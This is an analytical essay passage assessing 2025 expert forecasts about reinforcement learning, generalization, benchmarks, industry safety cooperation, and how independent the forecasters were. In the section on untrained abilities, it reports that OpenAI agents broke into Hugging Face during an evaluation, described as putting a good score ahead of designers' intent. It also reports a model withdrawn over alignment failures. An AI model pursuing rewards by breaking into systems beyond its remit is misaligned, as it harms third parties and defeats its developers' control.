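An earlier METR study, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, measured this weakness in terms of cost. Six models tried to shorten the time needed to train a small language model, a problem volunteers had already worked on for two years. People had needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 to spend per run, GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas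 were usable but many were not very original. METR had not tested the newest models, so the comparison may already be out of date.

Wiblin also describes experiments outside AI research, in which models run a simulated vending machine, organize live events, or manage a real café and shop, including its staff, suppliers and paperwork. Models still struggle with this kind of messy work, and he regards these experiments as the best available attempts to measure how far they fall behind on it.

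This supports Ord's prediction that benchmark scores would mean less than they once did, and Sutskever's complaint that models do better on tests than in use. But there are strong signs that coding agents are worth having at work, even if they fail at most of the longer tasks. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at the prices customers pay, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. In a survey, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months.

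Revenue supports the same conclusion, but it is a weaker test of the predictions because Sutskever had allowed for large sales even if progress stalled. Anthropic's revenue grew very fast, and the company has since had a very successful stock-market listing. A better test is Sutskever's forecast that the companies would become hard to tell apart. In the autumn, Google and OpenAI offered Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol at the same price, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*. One matching price is weak evidence for his forecast, especially since Anthropic was growing so fast.

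### Abilities nobody trained for

Ord's most interesting prediction, made in his Oxford AIGI essay, was that RL would produce fewer surprises like those from GPT-3 and GPT-4. He expected "a lot less of that going forward". Testing this requires knowing, for any new ability, whether a company trained for it and how far it is from what the company did train.

The mathematical discoveries do not count as surprises in this sense, because they show RL reaching great depth in a subject that companies chose, as Ord expected. Models' skill at breaking into computer systems is a better candidate. Mother Jones counts it among the year's main advances, along with mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. But finding a security flaw mostly requires reading code, guessing where it might fail and running programs to find out, and companies train models heavily on all three. Even if such skills appeared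 without any security training, they would show that RL on programming carries over to a related field. That would contradict the view that language models are as narrow as a Go program, but Ord did not claim this.

Unexpectedly good results in areas further from programming would be stronger evidence against him, but results there are mostly poor. METR's models were bad at designing evaluations, and in late November Mowshowitz still called AI "remarkably bad" at writing. The main exception is ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trained its models on similar games.

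In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Mother Jones cites the attack as a prominent example of models putting a good score ahead of what their designers wanted. If RL produced that priority, it carried over to a setting no one intended. Ord's prediction was about skills, though, and this is a tendency to pursue rewards.

Even a clear decline in surprises would not prove his explanation, because two other changes would reduce surprises even if RL generalized well. Companies now test models for many more abilities before release, so they discover more of them before the public can. They also train models on more kinds of tasks, which leaves fewer skills that nobody planned.

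### Caution and cooperation

Sutskever made another prediction that received much less attention. He told Patel that AI did not yet feel powerful to the people building it, because they kept seeing its mistakes. Once AI did feel powerful to them, he expected companies to become "much more paranoid" about safety, fierce competitors to work together on it, and governments and the public to want to act. He had predicted cooperation between rivals about three years earlier, and saw joint work by OpenAI and Anthropic as a first small step.

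Much of this happened within a year. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. OpenAI then pulled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably do what its developers intended. At the White House, the heads of the leading companies signed an accord that Mowshowitz describes as "morally binding". It allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards.

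Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic said it would give six staff from the outside evaluator METR much the same access as employees, and that OpenAI agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. He also reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in codebreaking.

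Companies also put more people on safety. At OpenAI, researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. It grew fastest after the Hugging Face attack. Sutskever expected companies to change when they saw how powerful AI was becoming, but OpenAI's figures suggest that an accident was needed. The two causes are hard to separate, because the agents had to be quite powerful to break in.

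The caution has had limits. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after pulling its predecessor, and in October it fired three safety employees, according to Mowshowitz. Sutskever also expected companies to converge on what a superintelligent AI should care about, but there is little sign of that. In November, critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand power to AI, and Amodei replied at length.

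This was still a good forecast, since competitors had strong commercial reasons not to cooperate. But Sutskever based it on his judgement about how people react to powerful technology, so it lends little support to his claim about how well models generalize. If anything, the outcome is in tension with that claim, because companies became frightened of models made largely with the methods he expected to peter out.

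### What continued progress cannot show

To judge how far RL on top of language models can go, outsiders would need to know how much of the later progress came from it, and companies do not publish this. Suppose a model's score rises by $a$ points for each tenfold increase in pre-training, $b$ points for RL and $c$ points for inference, while new methods add $m$ points a year. If a company increases all three tenfold in a year, the total gain is

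$$\Delta = a + b + c + m.$$

A gain of 16 points could be 12 from RL and 4 from everything else, or the reverse. Tracking the same company for longer does not separate the two if it keeps increasing everything together. Separating them would require a model trained with more RL and nothing else changed, and companies keep such experiments private.

Anthropic will not share more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which more spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Both can be right, because companies also spend money on staff, data and computing power for experiments, which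 METR did not rule out as causes.

OpenAI has made a small start on separating these causes. In November, it published its base models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well they predict text before any RL. If a model is short of $H$ bits of information about each token on average, its perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{H}.$$

Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token corresponds to a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A steady fall in perplexity would show that pre-training was still improving, contrary to Ord's reading of GPT-4.5. But it would not show how much the improved predictions helped on any task, or what RL added afterwards. OpenAI proposed that other companies publish the same figures to help the industry control its pace.

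Continued progress refutes predictions of a stall in 2026, but it doesn't refute Sutskever's claim that something important is still missing. A better test of that claim would be a model that learned an unfamiliar job over several weeks, as a new employee does, and kept what it had learned. Even that might not settle the argument, because Amodei could credit scaling, Sutskever could credit a new idea, and nobody else could judge without knowing how the company had built the model.

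In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) explains why he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive. He seems to have become much more optimistic about what such systems can achieve, without concluding that he was wrong about their limitations.

### How independent the statements were

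Agreement among five well-known people is better evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose that each person's estimate has the same uncertainty and that any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$. Their average is then only as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With five people and $\rho = 0.5$, that comes to about 1.7. Nobody can measure $\rho$ here, but the statements had enough in common that counting them as five separate opinions would be a mistake.

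Patel is the most obvious connection, because he conducted three of the interviews and brought ideas from one into the next. In the Sutskever interview, Patel linked poor generalization to sample efficiency and continual learning, and asked about companies that "stall out". Sutskever told him, "I believe you have advocated for continual learning more than other people," and then agreed with him. Their agreement on this point therefore partly reflects Patel's own argument.

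An interviewer also chooses his guests and headlines. If Patel preferred to talk to sceptics that autumn, the three sceptical interviews would reflect his preferences more than opinion in the field. He interviewed Amodei a few months later and argued with him at length, so he was not avoiding the other side. But many readers still came across all three interviews as a series on one podcast, which may have made the field's doubts seem more widespread than they were.

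The reasons behind the statements depended less on Patel. Sutton had been arguing against built-in human knowledge since at least 2019, Karpathy drew on his own work, and Ord used OpenAI's published charts. Sutskever would not reveal his best reasons, so nobody can tell how much they overlap with the others'.

The five also disagreed in ways they would not have if they had simply copied one another. Karpathy and Patel both published replies to Sutton, and Sutskever cared much less than Ord and Patel about the inefficiency of RL. The most widely supported claim among the five was that models do not keep learning after release, but even the company leaders accepted that this was true of 2025 models. They disputed whether it would prevent general intelligence, and the five had much less evidence to share on that question.
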